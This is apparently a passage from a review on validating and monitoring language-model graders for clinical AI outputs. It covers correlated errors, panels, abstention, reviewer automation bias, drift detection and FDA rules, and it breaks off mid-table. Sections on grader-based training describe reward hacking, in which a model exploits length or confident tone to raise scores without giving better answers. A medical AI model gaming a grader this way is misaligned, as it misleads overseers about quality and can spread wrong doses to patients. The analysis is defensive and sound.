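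The 60% and 42% figures measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They are not error correlations, because they don't measure how often both models are wrong on the same question. For a yes-or-no verdict, the figure would always be 100%, because only one wrong verdict is possible.

The MedJUDGE paper gives a correlation of 0.6 as a worst case for models from one family, but measured correlations come close to that for the strongest models, even those from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers to general questions. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent graders would.

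Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a lower average correlation, 0.39, when nine somewhat older models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two models came from different families. A panel drawn from several companies, which MedJUDGE recommends for its higher tiers, therefore avoids some shared errors, but its members are far from independent of each other.

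Both studies convert the average correlation into an effective number of graders:

effective graders = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Three graders with a correlation of 0.56 count as 1.4 independent graders, and nine with a correlation of 0.39 count as 2.2. At 0.39, adding more graders could never raise this effective number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The effective number measures how much independent information the votes contain, but it doesn't predict the majority's accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but majority accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three models from different companies had reached 93.3% on their own.

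### Shared blind spots

A grader cannot penalise an error it does not recognise. If a summary gives the wrong dose and the grader has learnt the same wrong dose, the summary passes, and the agreement between the two models looks like confirmation. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated most models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. It underrated stronger models because it marked their right answers wrong when its own were wrong.

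Adding graders doesn't help if they all miss the same things. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a test of whether models give in to simulated emergency patients, a panel of three graders agreed almost perfectly with two clinicians on the main question, with kappas of 0.94 and 0.96. But one clinician judged that the model had avoided the issue in 5% of the 95 conversations, and the other in 11%, while the panel never used that label. The agreement on the main question did not reveal this problem. Similarly, the Rwandan graders failed to notice demographic bias, and Williams and colleagues found that none of their panels matched the clinicians on that criterion.

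Unanimous verdicts are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. If the nine graders in Kohli's study had made errors independently, their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time, but 9.1% were wrong. Afrasyab (2026) got a worse result in a small medical test, reported in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and asked four graders from different companies whether models' answers dealt properly with the missing information. When all four graders approved an answer, the stricter of two independent clinicians agreed only 74% of the time, and the more lenient one 84%.

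### Training a model against a flawed grader

Shared errors can do more damage when developers use a grader's scores as the reward signal for training a model. Suppose a model recommends an outdated dose in three of every ten attempts, and the grader accepts only that dose as correct. The grader gives the three outdated answers full marks and deducts points from the seven correct ones, so training makes the outdated dose more common. The model's average score also rises, which could be mistaken for improvement.

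If the grader can't tell the correct dose from the wrong one, its scores don't favour either in training. The model can still learn to give the wrong dose more often if that dose tends to appear in answers with other features the grader scores highly, such as extra length or a confident tone. When a model learns to exploit such features without giving better answers, researchers call it reward hacking. A panel may prevent this if its members favour different features, but not if they all give long answers higher scores.

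Li, Akhtar and colleagues found three medical studies that used graders in training, and none that examined whether training had strengthened a shared error. How this happens is well understood, but nobody knows how often it affects medical models. Developers can check for it by having clinicians score the model's answers before and after training. If the grader's scores rise and the clinicians' scores don't, the model has learnt to get higher scores from the grader without giving answers that clinicians rate as better.

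### What panels have achieved so far

Averaging works best when graders err in opposite directions. In the Rwandan study, Williams and colleagues built three panels and chose the weights in two of them to bring the average close to the clinicians' scores.

| Grader or panel | Criteria matched (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 alone | 4 |
| Panel weighted to minimise absolute error | 5 |
| Panel weighted to minimise squared error | 4 |
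| All five graders, equal weights | 1 |

The best panel gave most of its weight to Claude, which was slightly harsh, and Gemini, which was very lenient. It beat Claude alone by one criterion. That gain might disappear on new answers, because the researchers fitted the weights to the same clinicians' scores they used to judge the panel. The weights also may not suit other tasks, since Buckley and colleagues found that a grader can be harsh on one task and lenient on another.

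Equal weights did have one advantage in Rwanda. Most of the panel's graders were less accurate in Kinyarwanda than in English, but some became harsher and others more lenient, so the equal-weight panel's average error was practically the same in both languages.

Pakull and colleagues at Essen took a majority vote of three open-weight models and found no measurable gain to justify the extra computing. The vote still favoured model-written discharge summaries, as did every grader they tested. They suspect that outlying grades from some of the models worsened the result. They did not try weighted votes or let the graders discuss a case.

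Other medical studies are more favourable to panels. Li and colleagues note that panels had some of the highest agreement figures in their review, including one that reached 0.90 on lung cancer questions. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of graders agreed with the original expert panels better than a second human panel did, though the second panel rescored only 30 cases. Panels can do well, but comparing them with people or with other studies can't show whether their best member would have done just as well alone.

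*DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, reports a kappa of 0.73 between its three-grader panel and individual clinicians, compared with 0.64 between the clinicians. Its developers chose the panel as the best of 455 possible trios, apparently using the same clinicians' labels they used to calculate the 0.73, so some of the panel's lead is probably due to chance.

### When is a panel worth its cost?

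Price is seldom the main objection to using several graders. In Rwanda, five graders would have cost about $0.60 per answer if each were as expensive as the most expensive one, compared with $9.17 for human review. Extra grades are a greater burden for a hospital that runs models on its own computers or has to wait for every verdict before showing a patient an answer.

A panel is most useful to a hospital that doesn't know which grader is best. Kohli's nine graders averaged 67.5% accuracy on the main dataset, and their majority vote reached 72.0%. But the best single grader reached 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best grader beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. A hospital that has validated its graders against clinicians knows which one did best, so it has less to gain from a vote.

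It may still want a second grader as a safety check, if the second one catches what the first misses. To find out, the hospital runs both graders on the same expert-labelled cases and counts their shared errors. Suppose each misses 10 of 100 harmful summaries. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about one. If they both miss six, the error correlation is:

r = (0.06 − 0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90) = 0.56

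Flagging every summary that either grader flags would then reduce the misses from ten to six. The hospital should repeat the count on sound summaries, because the second grader may also add many false alarms.

Kohli's estimates settled after about 200 cases, but those graders were wrong on roughly a third of them. Graders that seldom err need a larger sample to produce enough errors to compare. If the hospital has every grader's verdicts on labelled cases, it can also count how often each voting rule is wrong, without the formulas. Afrasyab did this with 50 answers. A rule that accepted an answer on two of four votes approved 16 answers that the stricter clinician had rejected, while a rule that required all four votes approved 8. Grok 4.3 alone approved 9, so it did about as well as the unanimous rule. With so few answers, the ranking could easily change on new cases.

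Mistakes in the experts' labels can make graders' errors seem to overlap more than they do. Suppose three graders are each wrong 4% of the time, independently, and 4% of the labels are also wrong. Each grader will appear to be about 92% accurate, and the apparent correlation between any two graders' errors will be 0.46, because when a label is wrong, all three graders are usually right and are all counted as wrong. Clinicians should therefore recheck every case in which all the graders disagreed with the label, without being told which verdict came from the graders.

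## What must clinicians still check once a grader is in use?

A validated grader still makes mistakes, and how many of them reach patients depends on how the hospital uses its scores. Pakull and colleagues distinguish three roles. A grader can rank versions of a model before use, sort outputs so that clinicians read only some of them, or decide alone which outputs are acceptable.

### Ranking, sorting and deciding alone

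When a grader only ranks models, a wrong grade cannot directly affect a patient's care, and clinicians have time to check the result before the hospital acts on it. Pakull and colleagues think that even a biased grader may rank versions of a model consistently if the test conditions stay fixed and the bias is reported with the scores. This works only if the bias affects all the candidates equally. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, leading models repeated specialists' comparisons of clinical AI tools. The models generally picked the same winner as the specialists, but they ordered the other tools differently and reported more lopsided results. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its ratings correlated negatively with the specialists' (Kendall's tau of −0.20, where 1 is the same order and −1 the reverse). Clinicians should therefore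 compare the leading candidates' outputs themselves before the hospital buys a model.

When a grader is used for sorting, clinicians read only the outputs it flags. Pakull and colleagues consider this a reasonable use of current graders, but unflagged outputs go through without review, so the grader's verdict on them is in effect final.

When a grader decides alone on every output, as in CareGuardAI, clinicians are left to find mistakes after patients have seen them. Pakull and colleagues rule out using the models they tested this way, because those models missed serious errors and favored model-written text. Collaco and colleagues also want physicians to keep reviewing uncertain and safety-sensitive cases, although their grader agreed closely with physicians. A hospital that still lets a grader decide alone should restrict it to topics where staff can correct an error in time.

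### The workload of a sorting grader

Suppose a hospital's model produces 10,000 outputs, 2% of them harmful, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for review | 180 | 1,960 | 2,140 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 7,840 | 7,860 |
| All outputs | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

At ten minutes per output, clinicians would spend about 357 hours reviewing the flagged outputs, compared with 1,667 hours for all 10,000. If the 10,000 outputs came from one month, the hospital would still need more than two full-time clinicians to review the flagged ones. They would spend 327 of the 357 hours on false alarms, because only about one flag in 12 would be correct.

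Staffing depends almost entirely on the grader's specificity. If specificity rose to 90%, the queue would shrink to 1,160 outputs, or 193 hours of review. Raising sensitivity to 95% would add only ten outputs. If specificity fell to 75%, the queue would grow by 490 outputs, and a hospital without spare reviewers would be tempted to release outputs unread or make the grader more lenient. The hospital should decide in advance to hold flagged outputs until someone has read them.

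The 20 harmful outputs that pass make up only 0.25% of the 7,860 unflagged outputs. Clinicians who checked 300 of these at random would find 0.76 harmful outputs on average, and would find none 47% of the time. Finding none would still be compatible with a harm rate of up to 1% among the unflagged outputs, which would mean about 78 harmful outputs and a miss rate of 30%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20, clinicians would have to read about 1,180 outputs, which would take nearly 200 hours.

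A sample of 300 can still reveal a large failure. If the grader's sensitivity fell to 50%, the sample would contain 3.8 harmful outputs on average. A hospital that investigates whenever it finds three or more would detect the fall 73% of the time, and would investigate a grader that is working normally about 4% of the time. The hospital can also combine monthly samples, as long as neither the grader nor the model it grades has changed. Clinicians may want to read extra outputs on dangerous topics such as anticoagulant doses, but they should count these separately because they aren't representative of the rest.

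### Graders that rarely abstain

A grader could make fewer errors by abstaining on outputs it is likely to misjudge, so that a clinician reads them instead. Philipp and colleagues examined how often graders abstain, using MedQADE, a German benchmark made from flashcards that medical students use to revise for their state examination. Each of its 3,800 questions is a sentence with one gap. Five language models filled the gaps, producing 19,000 answers. Ten physicians and nine graders then marked answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge.

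All ten physicians rated a shared set of 200 questions. Two physicians rated each of the other 3,600, and the tenth added a rating when those two disagreed on any answer. The researchers chose mostly questions on which no model had reproduced the flashcard's answer word for word, so the rated questions are probably harder than the full collection.

To compare graders with physicians fairly, the researchers measured each physician's agreement with the majority of the other nine. Kappa averaged 0.709. The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the full panel of ten physicians, with a 95% interval of 0.619 to 0.754. The best group of graders reached 0.695, so having graders vote added almost nothing.

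Five of the graders had also written answers. Four of them accepted their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than graders from other model families accepted the same answers. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, accepted its own 4 points less often.

Physicians abstained more often as the questions got harder, but seven of the nine graders abstained in at most 0.51% of evaluations. The table shows the physicians and five of the graders.

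| Rater | Kappa | Abstained on easiest questions | Abstained on hardest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.709 | 2.7% (median) | 13.7% (median) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.694 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.616 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.541 | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.444 | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.327 | 5.3% | 7.5% |

On the 200 shared questions, Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' majority on about 120 of 1,000 answers (12%). It abstained on none, so a hospital that referred answers to physicians only when the grader abstained would not have referred any of those 120.

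Philipp and colleagues' prompt may have discouraged abstention, because it told each model to act as a medical expert but allowed it to abstain only if it lacked medical expertise. The researchers also ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning. Flashcard answers are much shorter than discharge summaries, and the researchers state that their results do not establish clinical safety.

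Abstention is useful when a grader's errors are concentrated in the cases it refers to clinicians. More abstention is not necessarily better. Gemma 3 4B, for example, abstained most and agreed least with physicians. Suppose a grader gets 120 of 1,000 verdicts wrong and clinicians have time to review 100. A random 100 would include about 12 of the errors. If a referral rule selects 100 that include 60 of the errors, the error rate among the remaining 900 verdicts falls from 12% to 6.7%. Philipp and colleagues recommend plotting the error rate on the remaining cases against the share that the grader keeps, which would show how useful a referral rule is.

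### What else could trigger a referral?

Collaco and colleagues propose sending uncertain, discordant and safety-sensitive cases to physicians, though they have not yet tested this in live use. Several signals could identify such cases:

- **Disagreement.** The hospital can run the grader twice, or use graders from two families, and refer outputs on which the verdicts differ. If repeated runs disagree as often as they did in Essen, this could add hundreds of outputs per 10,000 to the queue. It will not find errors that both graders make.
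- **Missing evidence.** The Mayo Clinic grader names the guidance behind its verdict where it can. If no guidance applies, it leaves that field empty and falls back on the model's general knowledge. An empty field is a good reason for a physician to look.
- **Stated confidence.** The same grader rates its own confidence as high, medium or low. A hospital should first check on labelled cases that the low ratings really contain more errors.
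- **Topic or patient.** Some outputs warrant review whatever the verdict, such as advice on emergencies, or outputs about patients outside the group in which the hospital validated the grader.

Clegg and colleagues' rule of sending missed critical items to a person is another such trigger. The hospital can test each trigger on its validation cases and count the extra errors found per additional output that clinicians read.

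### When reviewers rely too much on the grade

The workload example assumes that clinicians recognise all 180 harmful outputs in the queue. If they recognised only 80%, they would miss 36, and 56 of the 200 harmful outputs would reach patients instead of 20.

People tend to accept automated advice even when they have evidence against it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Even very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%.

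Newer experiments have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the percentage of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw advice from an AI tool. In 560 assessments, they gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice 38 times and corrected a mistake 29 times. The 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, but the advice was often right, so the rate after wrong advice must have been higher. Time pressure did not make the switches to wrong advice more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

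*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from a randomised trial. AI assistance made a pathologist's answer less accurate in only 0.6% of observations and improved it more often. That rate depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong, so a hospital can't assume the same rate for its own reviewers.

Training may help clinicians resist automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulated study of breast imaging, found much less of this bias among residents with more radiology training, but included only 20 residents. Explanations are less dependable. Bokov and colleagues describe a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study they cite, explanations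 made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. Showing reviewers the grader's reasons could therefore make a wrong verdict more persuasive.

These experiments tested advice about patients, not a grader's verdict on another model's text, so the size of the effect may differ. When a grader sorts summaries, clinicians may read the ones it passed less carefully. Reviewers who find that 11 of every 12 flags are false may also start to dismiss the correct ones.

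### Reviewing before seeing the grade

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) describes a "Rubber-Stamp Effect", in which people under time pressure accept a verdict they have already seen. It also warns that experts who work without assistance make many labelling errors. Its solution, similar to MedFactEval's, is to have experts list the information an answer needs and have the model check only whether it is there.

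Reviewers, like the experts who label a validation set, should record their own verdict before seeing the grade, because they are supposed to catch the grader's mistakes. Seeing the AI's opinion first is not always harmful, however. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2026 trial in which clinicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

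If reviewers know that everything in their queue has been flagged, they can infer the grader's verdict even when it is hidden. The hospital can prevent this by mixing the random sample of 300 unflagged outputs into the queue without marking them. It can also add some outputs with known harmful errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 16 of 20, the grader and reviewers together are missing more harmful errors than the grader's error rate suggests.

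Mixed queues may also help clinicians stay practiced at finding errors unaided. Clinicians who only confirm or reject flags get little of this practice, but the hospital will need the skill whenever it has to label new cases. Short experiments like those above cannot show how quickly the skill fades.

### Who can overrule or suspend the grader?

Any clinician who reviews an output should be able to overrule the grader immediately and record why. European law requires a similar power for high-risk AI systems. The decision to suspend the grader should belong to a named clinician who is responsible for patient safety and does not report to the team that built or bought it. Otherwise, the decision may fall to people who have promised that the grader will save money.

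Reviewers need more than formal authority; they also need access to the patient's record and enough time to read it. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on software that drafts clinical notes, calls clinician oversight a "fragile safeguard" because clinicians can be accountable for a text without being able to see what it left out.

Suspending the grader also removes the check on the graded model, so the hospital needs a plan for the graded model's outputs. In the example above, reading all of them would take 1,667 hours. Few hospitals could find that time at short notice, so a hospital would usually have to suspend the graded model as well.

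### Detecting when a grader has changed

A grader's performance can change even if the hospital changes nothing. Philipp and colleagues requested the best grader in MedQADE, Gemini 3 Flash, under the name "gemini-flash-latest", which the provider can redirect to a newer model. A hospital that used the same name could end up using a grader it had never validated. It should request a fixed version where the provider offers one, or run an open-weight model on its own computers.

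For monitoring, Li, Akhtar and colleagues propose several measures in MedJUDGE:

- rerunning fixed test cases with known answers, with an alert if performance differs from the baseline by more than 5%
- a formal review if people override more than 15% of the grader's verdicts
- recalibration every quarter, for example, to keep up with clinical guidelines
- control charts, which show whether a measure has moved outside its normal range
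- full revalidation before any new version goes live

Like the framework's other thresholds, the 5% and 15% figures are proposals that still need testing.

A 5% deviation may be due to chance if there are too few test cases. Suppose 8% of a grader's verdicts change at random between runs, which is typical of the Essen graders. With 100 test cases, accuracy would differ from the baseline by more than five points in about one rerun in 20, even if nothing had changed. With 400 cases, this would almost never happen. A dangerous failure may also barely change the average, so even one newly missed fatal overdose should trigger a review.

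The 15% limit on overrides doesn't suit a sorting grader. In the workload example, clinicians would overrule 1,960 of 2,140 flags (92%) even though the grader was performing as expected. The overrides would also exceed the limit as a share of all 10,000 verdicts, at 19.6%. A better trigger is a clear change from the override rate in the validation study.

A fall in overrides is also ambiguous. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that when clinicians make few edits, the model may be accurate or the clinicians may not be checking carefully. In a study it cites on hospital quality measures, human error caused nearly half of the discrepancies between AI and human reviewers, so a second clinician should check a sample of overrides before the hospital counts them all as the grader's mistakes.

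### What a control chart can and cannot detect

A control chart plots a measure over time with limits, usually three standard deviations on either side of the expected value. If the hospital grades 1,000 outputs a week, it would expect to flag 21.4% of them, and the limits would be about 17.5% and 25.3%. A fall in the grader's specificity from 80% to 75% would raise the flagged rate to 26.3% and trigger an alert.

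If the graded model's harm rate doubled from 2% to 4%, however, the chart would probably not trigger an alert. The flagged rate would rise only to 22.8%, well inside the limits, because most flags are false alarms. The hospital should therefore also chart the number of flagged outputs that clinicians confirm as harmful. It would expect 18 a week, with an upper limit of about 31. Doubling the harm rate would raise the average to 36 and usually trigger an alert within a week or two.

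Neither chart would reveal harmful outputs that the grader had stopped flagging, so the hospital also needs the random sample and the fixed test cases. The test cases stay the same when patients or guidelines change, so they can miss problems that those changes cause.

| What changes | What can go wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's model or prompt | Verdicts become stricter or more lenient | Repeat the full validation |
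| The graded model or its prompt | New kinds of error appear | Have clinicians label new outputs and measure the error rates again |
| Clinical guidelines | The grader marks correct new advice as wrong | Update the rubric and the reference labels, then rerun the test cases |
| Patients, language or department | The original validation no longer applies | Label a sample from the new setting |
| The record system | The grader receives incomplete notes | Extract the test patients' records again and compare them with the originals |

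When the hospital finds a fault in a grader, it has to trace the outputs that the grader passed. Pakull and colleagues suggest storing each verdict in the hospital's record system with the model version, prompt, random seed and time. Staff could then find and recheck every summary graded after the grader changed and before anyone noticed.

### What hospitals check now

Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR lets clinicians question a patient's record and runs seven automated tasks, such as looking for patients who may be suitable for hospice care. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hospital monitors the system. Each new automated task gets a test set with answers that clinicians have agreed on, and staff rerun the test set whenever the provider updates or retires the underlying model. They also periodically extract some of the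 test patients' records again, which can reveal a data retrieval failure that would otherwise look like a model failure.

Clinicians mark whether they agree with the automated results, and their answers go into the test sets. They agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions. This feedback is easy to collect, but clinicians give it after seeing the model's answer, so the model's mistakes could gradually enter the test sets. One task, which looks for infections after surgery, flags cases generously, and the hospital's target is for reviewers to confirm 10% of them. That target is close to the 8% in the workload example, which suggests that a hospital can run a queue of mostly false alarms if the purpose is clear.

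For open-ended questions, Stanford grades a 10% sample of conversations. An automated check splits each summary into separate claims and compares them with the record. Between September and December 2025, it checked 719 summaries and found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. Users can also rate answers, but only about 5% of users do.

Results from Duke suggest that such counts may be too high. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues used a version of the same claim-checking method on 70 outputs from Scout, and the grader, GPT-4.1, flagged 51 claims. The researchers then hand-checked every claim in the outputs for five patients. All 170 claims that the grader had passed were correct, but the record supported 11 of the 17 it had flagged. Two of the other six were true but lacked a proper citation. If the same share of flags were false at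 Stanford, its summaries would contain about 0.8 unsupported claims each instead of 2.33.

The grader at Duke caught all six unsupported claims in this sample, but six are too few to establish a low miss rate. A grader that misses 39% of such claims would still catch all six about 5% of the time. The claim-by-claim method is also poorly suited to finding omissions, which Gao and colleagues say need further study.

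Clinicians at Duke now review outputs whenever Duke introduces a new use, and they also review a sample from daily practice. The reviewed cases go into a test set that staff use to calibrate the grader and to check the system after the model or prompt changes. Stanford's thoracic tumour board, where specialists discuss patients with chest cancers, also monitors its AI-written case summaries after deployment. *Development, Evaluation, and Deployment of a Multi-Agent System for Thoracic Tumor Board* reports a validation of the grader that scores the facts in those summaries.

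Other hospitals can start from CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, a template for discharge summaries from the Coalition for Health AI, an American industry group. It includes fields for how often to monitor the tool, whether the developer or the hospital is responsible, and how to give notice of a significant change. The hospital should fill these in before the first summary is used, because the developer may be the only one who knows that its model has changed and needs to be validated again.

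## What do medical AI rules require?

CHAI's template is voluntary, so a hospital that fills it in is accountable only to itself for the commitments it makes. Medical device and AI laws are binding, but the main ones in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom do not mention language models that grade other models. These laws apply to graders only through general terms, especially "intended use".

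The law treats whether a grader is itself a medical device separately from whether a regulator will accept its scores as evidence about another device. Two hypothetical graders illustrate the difference. A live grader reads every answer from a hospital's medication assistant and blocks the ones it rates as dangerous. A test grader scores 10,000 stored summaries for a company that wants to sell a summarising tool, and its scores never affect a patient's care.

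None of the 49 studies in the MedJUDGE review addressed liability or classification by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Li, Akhtar and colleagues note that all 49 were in the low and moderate risk categories, which is likely one reason for the omission.

### Is a blocking grader a medical device?

The FDA regulates software as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the four conditions for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline. It must also support a health professional's decision and let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendation.

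The live grader would have difficulty meeting the last two conditions. If the assistant's answers go to patients, the exclusion does not apply, because it covers only support for professionals. CITI Program, a training organisation, describes decision support for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory". If the answers go to clinicians, they never see a blocked answer, so they cannot review why the grader blocked it. A grader that displayed the answer with a warning, its reasons and the relevant guideline would be more likely to qualify for the exclusion. This is an inference from the conditions, not an FDA ruling.

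The 2026 guidance is slightly less strict than the 2022 version it replaced. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that FDA will now choose not to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy might cover a grader that warns against penicillin for an allergic patient, but it wouldn't cover one that doesn't show its reasons.

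How the rules apply also depends on who supplies the grader. If the company that makes the medication assistant builds the grader into it, and the assistant is a device, the grader is part of that device. FDA's current thinking is to assess the finished product, including its guardrails, rather than the underlying language model alone. The company would not need a separate application for the grader, but every change to the grader would be a change to the device. If the hospital buys or builds the grader separately, the grader needs its own classification.

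That current thinking comes from FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of August 2026. FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper describes. The comment period closed on October 19, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments.

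In the paper, FDA rates software on two scales, how independently it acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the agency's examples, in which advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advice on adjusting basal insulin ranks high. A grader that screens insulin advice without anyone checking its verdicts would presumably rank high too. FDA would also count refusing too much as a failure. A live grader with the 80% specificity used in earlier examples would block one sound answer in five, and its maker could not dismiss those errors as harmless caution.

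Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not help developers work out whether a given function is a device. Many tools that only draft or summarise notes may fall outside device law, and so may a grader that checks those notes.

### Will FDA accept a grader's scores?

The test grader is probably not a medical device, because nobody uses its scores to diagnose or treat anyone. But FDA's quality system regulation, which has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026, requires device makers to validate the software they use in their quality systems. A company that relies on a grader to show that its product works will therefore probably have to show that the grader works too, though the regulation doesn't specify how.

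FDA has not ruled out automated grading. A presentation from FDA's laboratories lists "model-based evaluation" as one of three ways to assess generative AI, alongside benchmarks and expert review. Under the discussion paper, companies would have to set the rubrics, expert adjudicators and acceptance criteria before testing, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Innolitics adds that the adjudicators should be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model, and quotes FDA's statement that this "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM".

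This is the clearest reference to graders in any of the American documents, but it extends only one condition to them, and the paper sets no policy. Innolitics, which builds graders for device companies, takes it to mean more: that FDA would accept a grader that is independent, qualified and validated against a subsample checked by people. Innolitics added the human-checked subsample, which is not in the quoted passage.

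Even so, a strict reading of the condition would bar a company whose device runs on Google's Gemini from using Gemini as its grader, which is what the Mayo Clinic researchers did. This independence guards against a conflict of interest, but it protects much less against mistakes that models from different companies share.

In October 2024, Innolitics asked FDA to accept a language model as the grader for a secondary test set. Engineers and radiologists would audit the grader's verdicts, with a target of accepting more than 95% of them, and a second leading model would check the first. The target would be too weak on its own, because a grader that passes every output can meet it when harmful outputs are rare. The second model would help only if it caught errors the first one missed.

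A grader's scores would also be only part of the evidence. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages of testing that FDA is considering. Benchmarks would test the product outside the clinic. Clinical confirmation would then test it in realistic use, for example by running it silently alongside normal care, having clinicians judge real cases, or conducting a prospective study. The test grader fits most naturally in the first stage.

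FDA might accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks if the maker monitored it closely after approval. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, reports that the agency asks whether "supervisory agents" could do some of this monitoring, and how to evaluate those agents. The firm also mentions FDA's existing programme for qualifying tools that help companies develop devices. FDA could in principle qualify a grader once, for a stated use, and let many companies rely on it. But the qualification would cover a version of the grader that its provider might retire within a year.

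Formal policy may be a long way off. Covington notes that FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, but key guidance followed only years after its 2021 action plan. In the meantime, the agency made policy by deciding individual applications. It has made few such decisions on generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, while Innolitics cites one clearance, in December 2025, for UpDoc, which combines a conversational model with a fixed protocol.

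### Updates that a grader selects

Device makers can agree with FDA in advance on some updates through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, the protocol for making and testing them, and their likely effects. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a company with such a plan need not file a new application for each change the plan covers.

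Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* explains that FDA guidance shows what the agency expects but creates no legally enforceable duties. Li, Akhtar and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that the guidance on these plans "mandates" ongoing evaluation. An authorised plan carries more weight, because a company that departs from it generally loses the benefit of the advance agreement.

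Suppose the summarising company has a change plan that lets it update its product's prompt whenever a new version scores higher. It tries 50 prompts and adopts the one the grader scores highest. That prompt may produce the safest summaries, or it may just produce long ones, which many graders score higher. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses this situation. FDA's guidance on change plans calls for a justified reference standard and for test data kept away from developers, but it sets no validation thresholds for graders. The discussion paper also doesn't specify what evidence is needed for a change selected by a grader.

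The same article proposes that companies test such a change with independent clinical evidence, under the protocol in their plan. The proposed requirements are untested, and the evidence for some of the problems behind them, such as reward hacking in models trained on medical rubrics, comes mainly from preprints. But the proposal fits the risk well, because a grader that was used to pick the best of 50 candidates is poorly suited to check whether that candidate is really better.

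Keeping test data away from developers helps prevent models from being fitted to the test questions. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) cites an experiment in which subtle changes to a programming benchmark cut the performance of 51 models by 39.4% on average, which suggests the models had been fitted to the original questions.

The live grader's own model can also change. FDA is considering responses to such changes that range from a note in the company's quality records to approval before the change takes effect. In January 2025, FDA published broader draft guidance on what to submit for AI-enabled devices and how to maintain them over their lifetime. Its device centre later put the draft on the "B-list" of guidance it planned to finalise, behind its main priorities.

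### Borrowing "context of use" from drug regulation

FDA has a more developed method for judging AI evidence, but it applies to drugs. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency set out seven steps for companies that use AI to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company defines the question the model will help answer, then the model's context of use (its exact role and scope). Next it assesses the risk, plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is good enough for that use. Covington still described the document as a draft in August 2026.

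Risk in this framework combines model influence, which is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how bad a wrong decision would be. The draft does not cover medical devices or hospital purchases, and applying it to a grader, as the table does, is an inference.

| | Live grader | Test grader |
|---|---|---|
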